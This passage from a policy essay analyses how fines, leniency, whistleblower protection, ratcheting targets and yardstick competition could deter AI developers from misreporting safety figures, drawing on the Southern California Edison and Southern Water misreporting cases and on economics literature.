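| Southern Water, legal maximum | £91.2 million | about £56 million | 62% |

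Nobody knows the real probability of detecting misreporting, because the records don't include firms that were never caught. But Edison's misreporting lasted about seven years and Southern Water's about eight, so a 70% chance of detection seems optimistic. Even the largest penalty Ofwat could legally impose, 10% of Southern Water's wastewater turnover, would have needed a higher chance of detection to deter misreporting than a regulator could probably promise.

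These calculations assume that the whole gain came from misreporting. If Edison would have earned half the money honestly, the required probability also halves, to 36%, because a full refund takes away the honest half as well. Edison had also claimed or planned to claim another $35 million that it never received. If we count that as part of what it stood to gain, the required probability rises to 79%. The formula leaves out legal costs and damage to a firm's reputation, and it treats the firm as a single person who knows what the fine will be.

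F could also include criminal penalties. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson* (Johnson, 2021) records 6,971 discharges of untreated sewage from 17 Southern Water sites between 2010 and 2015. The company was fined £90 million for them, a sum Johnson repeated when sentencing it again (Johnson, 2026, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson*). Most of that fine probably doesn't belong in the calculation, because it was for polluting the sea, and a company that had reported its results honestly could have received it too. Adding all of it to Ofwat's penalty would lower the required probability to 42%.

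In a later case over the staged visits themselves, the company's former chief executive and three others are charged with conspiracy to defraud, which carries up to ten years in prison, according to The Water Report. The former chief executive denies all wrongdoing. Managers who can go to prison for misreporting have a reason to prevent it even when the company would profit from it, because shareholders can't serve a prison sentence for them as they can pay a fine.

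Regulators can also change p directly. Environment Agency staff now shadow the water companies' sampling teams, and the agency is starting to take its own samples to compare with theirs (Environment Agency, *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*, 2026).

### Fines for AI developers and money held back

The same arithmetic suggests that fines in California and New York may be too small to deter misleading safety reports from AI developers. Suppose such a report lets a developer release a model a few weeks early, which is worth $50 million to it. The two states set fines of $1 million to $3 million per violation and don't require the developer to repay its gain. Misreporting is then unprofitable only if the expected fine, p × F, is at least the gain, G, so a single fine would not be enough even if detection were certain. If the developer also had to repay its gain, a $1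 million fine would still require a 98% chance of detection. With the EU's maximum fine, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, a chance of about 8% would be enough.

A low maximum can still produce a large fine if the law counts each day separately. Edison's maximum was $20,000 per offence. The CPUC's staff multiplied it by the number of days in seven years to get $51.1 million, and then counted satisfaction and safety as separate violations. If a law treated AI reports the same way, with a maximum of $1 million a day, a developer that left a false report uncorrected for 100 days would risk a $100 million fine.

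A payer that runs its own scheme can hold back rewards without waiting for the law to change. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year in rewards, and the payer holds each payment for five years. An exaggeration worth $2 million a year would gain the developer $10 million over that period, but getting caught would lose it the whole $50 million. The probability of detection needed to deter the exaggeration falls to 20%, even without a fine.

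Some of Edison's rewards were held back by accident. The company had asked for $20 million in satisfaction rewards for 2001 to 2003, but the CPUC hadn't yet paid them when the investigation began, so it refused. But a five-year delay makes a reward less motivating, and it would still have been too short to catch the early misreporting at Edison or Southern Water. A developer also shouldn't lose $50 million over an honest mistake, so the contract needs to let it appeal to someone other than the payer.

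### Lower penalties for firms that confess

A firm that discovers false figures in its own past reports has to decide whether to tell anyone. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how an authority can persuade it to. In their model, an offender who stays silent faces an inspection with probability p and a penalty s if the inspection finds the offence. An offender who confesses pays a smaller penalty r. Confessing is worthwhile when:

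**r ≤ p × s**

Suppose a regulator inspects 20% of developers and fines those that hid an incident $50 million. Staying silent costs an average of $10 million, so the penalty for confessing determines what happens:

| Penalty for confessing | What the offender does | Average cost of offending |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Stays silent | $10 million |
| $10 million | Confesses | $10 million |
| $2 million | Confesses | $2 million |

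If the penalty for developers who confess is $10 million, a violation costs them as much as it would without leniency, so deterrence doesn't change. But the regulator saves money because it has fewer developers to inspect. If 30 of 100 developers confess, it can inspect 20% of the other 70, or 14 developers instead of 20. Kaplow and Shavell show that in their basic model, there is always a scheme that saves money without weakening deterrence, although the advantage can disappear if processing confessions is expensive.

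The last row of the table shows how leniency can make violations less expensive. A regulator that cuts the penalty to $2 million still gets confessions, but some developers will decide that hiding an incident is now worth the penalty. Critics of British water regulation make a similar complaint about enforcement undertakings, in which a company promises to make amends and avoids prosecution. A reader's comment under the Environment Agency's *Media coverage on enforcement undertakings* (2026) argues that companies have routinely used them to escape court after serious and repeated pollution. This is only one reader's opinion, but it identifies the right concern.

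The discount should also depend on when the firm comes forward. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction when the authorities have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. If an employee's letter raises the chance of discovery from 20% to 80%, the right penalty for a firm that confesses in the example rises from $10 million to $40 million.

Edison came forward four months after such a letter. The administrative law judge thought the facts warranted a fine of $102 million but proposed $40 million because of the company's "excellent cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison is hit hard for fraud on survey*. The commissioners lowered it to $30 million because they did not want to discourage other utilities from investigating themselves, and because Edison had given up its legal right to keep its lawyers' interview notes secret. Much of what the public knows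 about the case comes from Edison's own investigations.

The refund makes this discount much smaller than it appears. If Edison had kept quiet and the CPUC had found out anyway, the company might have had to pay $182.9 million, including the highest proposed fine. It actually paid $110.7 million, so the 71% cut in the fine reduced the total by only 39%. Confessing would have looked cheaper to Edison only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 61%.

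A firm that put the chance of discovery at 20% would have confessed only if the total bill were below $36.6 million, less than half the refund. The CPUC could not have offered that without letting the firm keep most of its false rewards. Leniency will therefore rarely get a confession from a firm that misreports on purpose and feels safe. It is more useful for firms that have begun to fear discovery, and for those whose senior managers learn of a problem their staff created.

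Southern Water cooperated less well. Ofwat complained that the company was late to reveal that the Environment Agency was investigating it, and slow to supply good information early on. Ofwat still counted its later cooperation and its promises in its favour, and said the penalty would otherwise have been significantly greater than 6.7% of turnover. Since Ofwat had already fined the company for misreporting in 2008, it could reasonably have offered a smaller discount. A payer can avoid arguments about the size of a discount by publishing its discounts in advance and reserving the largest for a first offence that no outsider yet knows about.

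Kaplow and Shavell also point out that some offenders don't confess because they don't know what they have done. AI developers may deliberately stay ignorant, because a penalty on every reported incident gives them a reason to monitor less. Penalties for ordinary incidents that a developer finds and promptly reports should therefore be very low, perhaps zero. The payer can reserve heavy penalties for concealing an incident, falsifying the count, or failing to run the monitoring the scheme requires.

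### Insiders who raise the chance of detection

Edison's false data came to light through anonymous letters, not through the survey company or the regulator. The first, which a senior vice president received on March 11, 2003, alleged that planners were giving the survey company wrong phone numbers and that managers knew. Edison's auditors began a review two days later and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter, in November, alleged that managers had implicitly told planners to enter false numbers, and that directors and executives knew. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, Edison hired outside lawyers to investigate only after this second letter, and it went to the regulator the following March. The judge wrote that without a whistleblower the misconduct "might be continuing today".

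A little arithmetic shows why insiders matter so much to the deterrence condition. Edison identified at least 36 people involved in planning. Suppose each of 36 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting the misconduct in any given year, independently of the others. Over seven years, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

**1 − 0.995^(36 × 7) = 72%**

That is almost exactly the probability the formula required for Edison's fine. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the total probability falls to 22%, and the fine would have to be about ten times as large to have the same effect. Protecting insiders is likely to be much cheaper than multiplying fines by ten.

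The calculation assumes that someone acts on the report. In the Edison case, the first letter went to an executive, and the company's own auditors explained the problem away. At Severn Trent, an employee, David Donnelly, went straight to Ofwat in May 2004. Similarly, the company said that accountants at PricewaterhouseCoopers had investigated and found no overcharging. But Ofwat found that it had overcharged customers by £42 million and ordered it to repay the money, according to The Independent's *Severn Trent facing huge fine for lying to Ofwat*.

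But Ofwat could not support Donnelly's further allegations that directors had ordered the false calculations and that many people knew. A whistleblower can easily be right about the numbers but wrong about who was responsible, or unable to prove it. Protection should therefore depend on whether the person had reasonable grounds for the report, not on whether every allegation is upheld.

People who took part in the misreporting know the most about it and have the most to fear. Edison fired one employee, suspended seven without pay and reprimanded eleven. The economists Angelucci and Han note that leniency schemes usually reduce the penalty for a company that reports itself, and often protect its employees too, but schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. A payer could ask developers to promise that an engineer who helped alter a safety figure will keep their job if they are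 the first to report it. The company and its employees would then each have a reason to report first. The promise shouldn't cover whoever organised the misreporting, because a manager could then order it and claim the protection.

### Protection for AI staff and the dismissals at OpenAI

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

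These rules leave gaps in protection for people who report problems under an incentive scheme. They don't cover an engineer on another team who learns by chance that an incident count is false, although other employment laws may help. They also might not cover a safety engineer who reports a misleading figure that is unrelated to catastrophe and doesn't violate SB 53. The list of people an employee may tell doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR.

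That last gap mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of the violations.

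The researchers disagree. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

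The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An AI company has real secrets, and working on safety doesn't entitle an employee to disclose them. But OpenAI is asking outsiders to trust an investigation whose findings they can't see. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees less willing to speak up. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about them had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who can't tell what the violation was may decide it is safest to tell an auditor as little as possible.

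A payer can reduce this risk through the audit contract, which can name the staff who may speak to the auditor, list the few subjects they must avoid, and let them discuss everything else without asking permission. If the developer dismisses any of them, the contract can require it to explain why to an independent reviewer, who could read the confidential evidence and publish a short finding. The review would also help the developer if it found that the employee had leaked something unrelated to the audit.

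### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Being paid in shares can put pressure on staff even when nobody threatens them. AI companies typically pay their employees partly in shares, including those who judge whether a new model is safe to release. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of shares, and a six-month delay would cut their value by 15%. Recommending the delay would cost the evaluator $300,000, even if everyone at the company welcomed the advice.

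One proposal is to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash. Critics reply that owning shares makes an evaluator's warning more convincing, because colleagues can see that the evaluator is giving up money by raising it. Evaluators who are paid the same way as everyone else may also seem more like colleagues than opposing inspectors, so others may be more willing to listen.

This argument has some force in a company where warnings are easy to ignore. But evaluators who would lose $300,000 by giving a warning may persuade themselves not to give it, and nobody will notice the missing warnings. A company can instead address the credibility problem by deciding before the tests which results will stop a release. The decision then depends much less on whether colleagues find the evaluator loyal. The Gujarat audit experiment, where flat pay was one of several changes, gives the proposal some indirect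 support.

Cost is a weaker objection than it seems, because the company would need to replace shares with cash only for the few employees who evaluate risks. Doing so for the whole staff could be very expensive, but if 50 evaluators each receive $600,000 a year in shares, paying them in cash instead would cost $30 million a year. The company would have to define who counts as an evaluator and include the executives who make the final decision. People moving into the role would need to sell the shares they already own, or they might be paid in cash while still holding a lot of stock.

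Cash bonuses can create the same conflict if they depend on launching products on time or keeping incident counts low. After its settlement, Southern Water agreed to pay no bonus for an employee's personal targets on wastewater compliance unless the whole company met its commitments. This stops staff from profiting while the company fails, but one bad result can cost many colleagues their bonuses. Edison's investigators blamed similar group bonuses for missing injury reports. A fixed salary is safer for people who produce or check safety figures. The company can judge them on whether someone else who repeats the work gets the same findings.

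## Raising targets without punishing good performance

A payer also has to decide how to set the target after a good year. Suppose an AI developer earns a bonus for each incident below a target of 60 a quarter, and gets its count down to 40. If the payer then lowers the target to 40, the developer will earn nothing for repeating that result. Engineers who expect this may stop at 55. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people make less effort because good results would lead to a harder target.

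### From Soviet factories to regulators

Soviet planners gave each factory a production target and paid bonuses for meeting or beating it. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* described two ways managers protected themselves. Before planners set a target, managers could understate the factory's capacity. Afterwards, they could hold back production, because planners used each year's output as the starting point for the next year's target. Managers whose target was far out of reach might even fail badly on purpose, in the hope of getting an easier one.

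A reform that began in 1971 dealt with the understatement by rewarding managers for choosing accurate targets. Planners proposed a target, and the factory could choose a higher or lower one. Suppose each unit added to the target raises the planned bonus by 1 rouble, each unit produced above it earns 0.7 roubles, and each unit short of it costs 1.3. A manager who knows the factory can make 80 units does best by choosing 80. Choosing 70 gives up 10 roubles and earns back only 7, while choosing 90 gains 10 roubles and then loses 13. With these numbers, a manager who is unsure how much the factory can make should choose a target it has an even chance of reaching.

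The reform did less to stop factories from holding back. Planners were supposed to fix the numbers for five years, which would at least delay the harder target. But Weitzman noted that Soviet authorities had changed bonus schemes before, and it was too early to know whether they would leave this one alone.

### How much of the reward survives

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed how a firm weighs higher rewards now against harder targets later. In a simple version, a developer earns b for each point by which its safety score exceeds the target. After each year, the payer closes a share λ of the gap:

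**next target = this target + λ × (score − this target)**

Now suppose the developer scores one extra point in a single year. It earns b at once. Next year's target is λ points higher, which costs the developer λb. A year later, a share (1 − λ) of that increase remains, so the cost is λ(1 − λ)b, and it continues to shrink in the same way. If the developer discounts future money at a rate r, the total cost is:

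**b × [λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …]**

Each term is (1 − λ)/(1 + r) times the one before, so the series adds up to b × λ/(r + λ). Subtracting this from b leaves:

**lasting incentive = b × r / (r + λ)**

With a discount rate of 10% and a target that closes half the gap each year, the developer's net gain is 0.1/0.6 of b, or one sixth. If b is $6 million, the developer gains $6 million now. Its losses in the following years have present values of $2.7 million, $1.2 million, $0.6 million and so on, which total $5 million and leave a net gain of $1 million.

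The same fraction applies to lasting improvements. A safeguard that permanently adds one point is worth 11b to the developer if the target never moves, and about 1.8b if the target closes half the gap each year.

The ratchet weakens the incentive to exaggerate as much as the incentive to improve, because a false point also raises later targets. In the simple model of exaggeration used earlier, real improvement and overstatement would both shrink to a sixth of their size, so the payer would get less safety and the same proportion of the score would be exaggeration.

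### When the regulator can't promise to ignore good results

Weitzman's formula assumes that the payer follows a known rule. Many regulators instead look at the latest results and write whatever scheme now seems best. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models this. In the model, the firm knows whether it is highly productive but the planner doesn't, and the planner writes a new scheme after seeing the first year's output.

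Suppose a regulator pays developers $1 million for each point of safety improvement, minus a fixed charge of $5 million. A weak developer spends $5 million to improve by 10 points and breaks even. A strong developer can improve by 20 points for $10 million, or by 10 points for only $2.5 million. If it improves by 20, the regulator learns that it is strong and raises the charge until the developer only breaks even. If it stops at 10, the regulator assumes it is weak and keeps the charge the same, so the developer can improve by 20 points in the second year and keep the profit.

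| Strong developer's choice in year one | Profit in year one | Profit in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves by 20 points | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Stops at 10 points | $2.5 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |

The developer loses $2.5 million by hiding its ability and gains $5 million, which is worth about $4.5 million after discounting. The public gets 10 fewer points of safety for a year.

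Strong firms reveal their strength if hiding it costs them more now than it will gain them later. If hiding costs somewhat less than it gains, they hide some of the time, and if it costs much less, they all hide. The more of them hide, the more a regulator suspects modest results, and the less generous its next scheme becomes. The regulator can also make hiding more expensive by paying a higher bonus in the first year. In the example, about $1.35 million a point would be enough. Freixas and colleagues find that when a higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be if there were no second year.

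The problem gets worse when there are many levels of ability instead of two. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) proves that no first-year scheme can then get every firm to reveal its ability. In the example, a developer that improves by 19 points instead of 20 loses only about $25,000, because the last point costs almost as much as it earns. But if the regulator mistakes it for a slightly weaker developer, it keeps about $500,000 the next year. Every developer except the weakest therefore wants to look a little worse than it is.

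Laffont and Tirole also show that the ratchet effect disappears if the regulator can commit to offering the same scheme in both years, ignoring what it learns in between. The regulator would then have to keep overpaying a firm that has shown it could manage with less. Laffont and Tirole doubt that regulators can usually make such a promise, because one administration can't bind the next and nobody can write a contract for technologies that don't exist yet. The second reason is especially strong in AI.

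### How workers and managers respond

Workers have long described the ratchet effect. In 1931, one told a researcher that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity". The effect is harder to measure, because firms rarely change how they adjust targets without also changing much else.

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) examines ratcheting, the practice of raising targets after good performance, at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Before August 2016, supervisors in about half of its sales units set each salesperson's goals as they liked. Some raised goals sharply after good months and others hardly did. The company then moved everyone to a single formula, so some staff faced more ratcheting than before and others less. Sales rose by an average of 19% for each standard-deviation fall in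 ratcheting. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that ending ratcheting would raise sales by 34–39%, but they treat this as an upper bound because no firm could credibly promise to ignore past sales forever.

Introducing some ratcheting where there had been none reduced sales twice as much as going from an average amount to a high one. A payer may therefore gain little by softening a harsh ratchet without removing it.

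CCU's new formula was itself a ratchet. Each monthly goal combined 25% of the previous month's sales, 15% and 10% of the two months before that, and 50% of the same month a year earlier. An extra case sold today would add a total of one case to goals over the following year. Under this formula, staff sold about 12% less per day once they had reached 90% of their monthly goal, and 27% less once they had passed 120%. Some of that slowdown may come from the pay scale, which stopped rising at 125% of the goal. But CCU kept the same pay scale throughout the reorganisation, so the pay scale can't easily explain the 19%.

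Competition can protect people from the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which the effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and almost disappeared with it. This was true whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. A worker whose employer raises the target too far can take a good record elsewhere. An AI developer could similarly move to another insurer, but it can't change its regulator without leaving the market. The ratchet effect is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for regulators than for insurers.

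Senior managers may not suffer much from the ratchet effect either. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised managers' targets after good years, but the managers found their new targets easier than the old ones, so Matějka and colleagues reject the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was stronger where managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term commitments were more credible.

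This is encouraging because it suggests that companies can restrain themselves. But an easier target doesn't guarantee that managers keep the full incentive to improve. If a manager makes a lasting improvement of 10 points and the target rises by 5, the next year will feel easier. Under Weitzman's formula, a target that keeps moving this way still takes away five sixths of what the improvement would have earned under a fixed target.

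### How Edison's false data moved its targets

At Southern California Edison, the ratchet was based partly on data that staff had manipulated. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first satisfaction target, 64%, was the company's survey result from 1992. The first injury target, 13.0 cases per 200,000 hours worked, came from records for 1987 to 1993.

By 2001 Edison was reporting far better results than either target required, and the state's Office of Ratepayer Advocates called the injury target "lenient". Using only data from 1999 and 2000, the office proposed new targets of 74% for satisfaction and 5.8 for injuries. Edison replied that raising standards because performance had improved would undercut the incentive. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Petition to Modify Southern California Edison Company's Performance Based Ratemaking*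 (2002) took a middle course. It accepted that "a dramatic ratcheting of performance criteria" could discourage improvement, and used longer averages to set the satisfaction target at 69% (from 1992–2000 results) and the injury target at 9.8 (from 1994–2000 results). In 2003 the injury target fell to 8.6 as the seven-year average moved forward. An earlier draft from the commission would have suspended the injury incentive as unnecessary.

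If the advocates' figures reflect Edison's recent results, the 2002 decision closed half of the gap for satisfaction and 44% of the gap for injuries. In Weitzman's terms, λ was about 0.5, although the CPUC had waited five years before moving the targets. The change made a large difference to what each satisfaction score would earn:

| Average satisfaction score | Payment in 1997–2001 | Payment in 2002–2003 |
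|---|---|---|
| 64% | $0 | −$4 million |
| 68% | $2 million | $0 |
| 72% | $10 million | $0 |
| 74% | $10 million | $4 million |

The CPUC had treated the improvement as real, because the first anonymous letter about false data arrived eleven months after the decision. Four of the nine years in the satisfaction average, and four of the seven in the injury average, came from the period of manipulation. If the manipulation added 3 points in each of those four years, the new satisfaction target was 1.3 points too high. The advocates' two-year average would have made it 3 points too high, so a long average also limits the damage from false data.

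An office that kept honest records then had to help the company meet a target that other offices' cheating had raised. The CPUC made no finding about this, but it follows from how the CPUC calculated the target. The higher target also gave Edison a reason to keep cheating. If its true score was 64%, reporting it would have cost Edison nothing in 2001 and $4 million in 2002.

The injury targets were also flawed because Edison had failed to collect many first-aid cases even in the years used to set the original 13.0. For a company of about 12,000 employees, the 2002 target of 9.8 allowed roughly 1,200 cases a year. Edison reported 371, but so many first-aid cases were missing that the true number may have been well above the target. A company that starts counting properly will compare badly with a target based on incomplete records.

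Past results also affected how much customers paid towards staff bonuses. The California Public Utilities Commission forecast bonuses of $73.4 million, based on the average Edison had paid in 1999 and 2000. Some of those payments depended on satisfaction and safety goals, so false results in those years could raise customers' bills years later. Edison pointed out that these goals made up at most 40% of the total in the business unit where the planners worked.

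### What AI developers would hide and what they would exaggerate

No major scheme yet pays AI developers for meeting a safety target that changes over time, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond, but their incentives are easy to work out. Suppose a developer builds a monitor that blocks 95% of its agents' unauthorised actions, and its target is 80%. If it reports 95%, it can expect a much harder target next year. It could use the monitor on every agent and report 85%, which would be dishonest but would leave the public protected. Or it could run the monitor on only some of its agents and truthfully report 85%, leaving the public less protected.

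A stricter audit could therefore make matters worse. If the auditor can detect a false report of 85% but can't tell how well the monitor would work on all the agents, the developer may hold back the safeguard itself. A payer should fix the way the target moves before it relies on audits to prevent false reports.

Developers have the opposite incentive when a figure won't be used to set a later target. A product announcement or system card helps to sell the model, so the developer will want the monitor to look as good as possible. A developer might say in an announcement that its monitor blocks 95% of unauthorised actions, but report 85% to the regulator. A payer can require developers to use the same figure in both places, or to explain the difference.

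If developers know that next year's results will be the baseline for their first target, they have a reason to postpone improvements until the year after. The payer can avoid this by using data from before anyone knew about the scheme. Edison's first targets came almost entirely from such data, which protected them from deliberate manipulation but didn't make the injury records complete.

### Choosing how the target moves

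The table shows how much of the reward for one extra point, scored in a single period, the developer would eventually keep under several rules for moving a target. It assumes a discount rate of 10% a year.

| How the payer sets the target | Share of the reward kept |
|---|---|
| Never uses the developer's own results | 100% |
| Uses the average of the last seven years, updated yearly | 30% |
| Closes half the gap every year | 17% |
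| Uses the average of the last two years, updated yearly | 13% |
| Closes half the gap every quarter | 5% |
| Fixes it for five years, then uses the average of those years | 48% in the first year, 24% in the last |
| Fixes it for five years, then uses the last year's result | 100% in the first four years, −279% in the last |

**Slower updating** preserves more of the incentive, but the payer keeps paying for old improvements. After the 2002 decision, Edison would still have earned $4 million a year for a score of 74%, which it had apparently already reached. Long averages are the more serious problem for AI, because a seven-year average would include data from before the first widely used chatbots. A payer could average the last four quarters instead, but the developer would keep only about 6% of the reward.

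**Fixed multi-year targets** work well early in the period but reward delay near the end, as the last row of the table shows. A developer that earned $1 million for an extra point in the fifth year would lose about $3.8 million over the next five years, so it would do better to hold back a new safeguard until the next period. Basing the next target on the average of all five years removes most of this incentive.

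AI can also change so much in five years that a target written for chatbots may be meaningless for agents that can use a company's computers. If the target turns out to be far too easy, the payer will come under pressure to break its promise, and developers who expect that will hold back from the start. Fixing the target for only one year makes the promise more believable but protects much less of the reward.

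The payer can instead publish a timetable for tightening the target. The CPUC did something similar with Edison's prices, which it let rise each year by inflation minus a productivity factor. It set the factor in advance at 1.2% for 1997, 1.4% for 1998 and 1.6% from 1999, so an unexpected saving in 1997 did not raise the factor for 1998. For AI, the payer could announce that the permitted rate of unauthorised actions will fall by 30% a year, regardless of how any developer performs.

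Such a timetable may turn out to be too easy or impossible, so the payer should also state in advance what would reopen it. A sensible trigger would be an outside event, such as developers giving agents a new kind of access, rather than the developer's own success. Edison's price scheme required a review if the company's return on equity was 6 percentage points above its benchmark, which gave Edison a reason to stop finding savings if it got close to that level.

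**Outside data** can protect the incentive completely, as long as the developer's own results don't affect its target. The payer could base the target on the level of harm that the public will tolerate, an independent laboratory's tests of available safeguards, or the results of rival firms. Having an outsider measure the developer's own performance would keep false data out of the target, but a good result would still make the next target harder. The main drawback of outside data is that they go out of date quickly. If new models arrive every few months, someone has to pay for new tests just as often. The laboratory also won't know about safeguards that developers keep secret.

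**Correcting targets after a restatement** addresses false data, not the ratchet. When a payer learns that earlier results were wrong, it should recalculate every target that used them. In the Edison example, lowering the satisfaction target by 1.3 points would have been worth up to $2.7 million a year to the company. Because an easier target would benefit a firm that cheated, the correction should apply only to future years, and the firm should still have to repay the rewards it earned from false results. Correction also depends on good records, which Edison didn't have.

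AI developers can make this much easier by keeping the logs of their agents' runs. The developer described at the start had fewer incidents than the year before, but its reported incidents rose from 60 to 72 because it detected a larger share of them. It would miss a target based on the previous year's reports. But if it ran its new monitor, which catches 90% of incidents, over the previous year's logs, it would find about 90 of that year's 100 incidents instead of 60. The payer could then see that incidents had fallen by 20%, from 90 to 72. The payer would need a new comparison each time the monitor changed, which could be every few months. To keep the cost down, the developer could scan only a random sample of the old runs, provided that an outsider drew the sample.

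## Judging developers against one another

A payer can prevent a developer's good results from raising its own target by basing the target on its rivals' results. This is yardstick competition, which Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed for regulated monopolies. A monopoly has little reason to cut costs if the regulator sets its price to cover whatever it spends. In Shleifer's scheme, as Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000), in *Yardstick competition*, explain it, the regulator compares each firm with an imaginary firm made up of all the others:

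**price a firm may charge = average cost of the other firms**

Suppose a regulator bases the price each of five water companies may charge on the costs of the other four. If all five spend £1.10 to supply a unit of water, each may charge £1.10. If one then cuts its cost to £0.90, it can still charge £1.10 and keep the 20p, but the prices its rivals may charge fall. The regulator doesn't need to know how cheaply anyone could supply water, because each company's costs provide evidence about the others'.

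Shleifer noted that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, was already doing something similar. Since 1983 it has paid hospitals a flat rate for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating the patient's diagnosis. Hospitals could profit by sending patients home too early, but there is little evidence that they did. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) reports that the average Medicare stay shortened by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that discharged patients were sicker. Some of that fall may predate the new payments.

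The method works best under three conditions. The firms have to be comparable, or the regulator has to adjust for their differences. Outside events should affect all the firms similarly, so that a drought, for example, raises everyone's costs and no firm loses by comparison. And the firms must not collude.

### A yardstick for safety incidents

For AI, a payer could compare reported incidents instead of costs. With five developers, each would receive:

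**payment = b × (average reported by the other four − own reported incidents)**

If b is $1 million, the payments might look like this:

| Developer | Reported incidents | Average of the other four | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | −$25 million |
| B | 50 | 37.5 | −$12.5 million |
| C | 40 | 40 | $0 |
| D | 30 | 42.5 | $12.5 million |
| E | 20 | 45 | $25 million |

The payments always add up to zero, so the scheme needs no outside funding. If a new hacking technique causes 20 more incidents at every developer, no payment changes. If D prevents one more incident, it earns $1 million now without facing a harder target next year, so the ratchet effect disappears.

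D also earns $1 million by hiding an incident, and each of its four rivals loses $250,000. Removing the ratchet restores the incentive to hide incidents as well as the incentive to improve safety. A developer that kept only a sixth of its reward under the ratchet would now keep all of it, whether the improvement was real or false. A payer who switches to comparisons therefore needs stronger audits than before.

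If all five developers hide 10 incidents each, nobody's payment changes, but the average number of reported incidents falls from 40 to 30, so the public sees a 25% improvement that didn't happen. With a fixed target, the payer would at least have noticed a larger bill. Under the yardstick, only an honest developer has a reason to complain. If E hides none while the other four hide 10 each, E loses $10 million.

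The scheme also discourages developers from helping each other. Suppose D invents a safeguard that would prevent 10 incidents at any developer that used it. D earns $10 million if it keeps the method secret, but nothing extra if it publishes the method and everyone adopts it. Canoy and colleagues list this among the main side effects of yardstick competition, since firms may invest less in things that benefit the whole industry. This is a serious drawback for AI safety because a published method can protect far more people than a secret one. The payer could reward published safeguards separately, for instance by how many incidents they prevent at other companies.

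### Why rivals might agree not to compete

Suppose each of five developers could prevent 10 incidents by spending $6 million. Any one of them would do it, because doing so would earn it $10 million. But if all five do it, the payments don't change and each is $6 million worse off. They would all gain by agreeing to do nothing, but the public would suffer 50 more incidents. Shleifer warned of this "susceptibility to collusive manipulation".

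Developers can collude on effort, by agreeing not to improve, or on reporting, by agreeing on what to submit. If payments depend only on how developers compare with one another, hiding incidents together earns them nothing from the payer. They might do it anyway because a low industry total of reported incidents reassures customers and makes legislators less likely to intervene. It would also conceal an agreement not to improve.

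*Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) models firms that make a secret agreement before they learn how productive they will be and can't communicate afterwards. In this model, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other. But a regulator who has to guard against it loses the benefit of yardstick competition as the firms' private information becomes almost perfectly correlated. Very similar firms are the easiest to compare, so collusion can make the method fail where it looks most promising. AI companies would not find it hard to disguise such payments, because some already do business with each other. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

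### Experiments with yardstick competition

Firms may be able to collude without a secret agreement. In *Collusion under yardstick competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) paired students for 50 rounds, each running a regional monopoly. The students knew the number of rounds in advance. In each round, both chose a cost level between 0 and 25, and the regulator's rule then capped their prices. High costs gave the students, as managers, a private benefit representing an easier life. This benefit peaked at a cost of 20, while the best level for society was 4.

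Sixteen pairs played under Shleifer's rule, in which each firm's price cap was the other firm's cost. For another 13 pairs, the cap was the average of both firms' costs, so cutting your own cost also lowered your own price. In theory, Shleifer's rule should have worked perfectly and the average rule a little less well. The results came out the other way round:

| | Shleifer's rule | Average rule |
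|---|---|---|
| Cost level if firms compete | 4 | 13.1 |
| Predicted welfare if firms compete, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 91% |
| Actual welfare | 76% | 88% |
| Rounds of perfect collusion, out of 50 | 27.3 | 11.3 |

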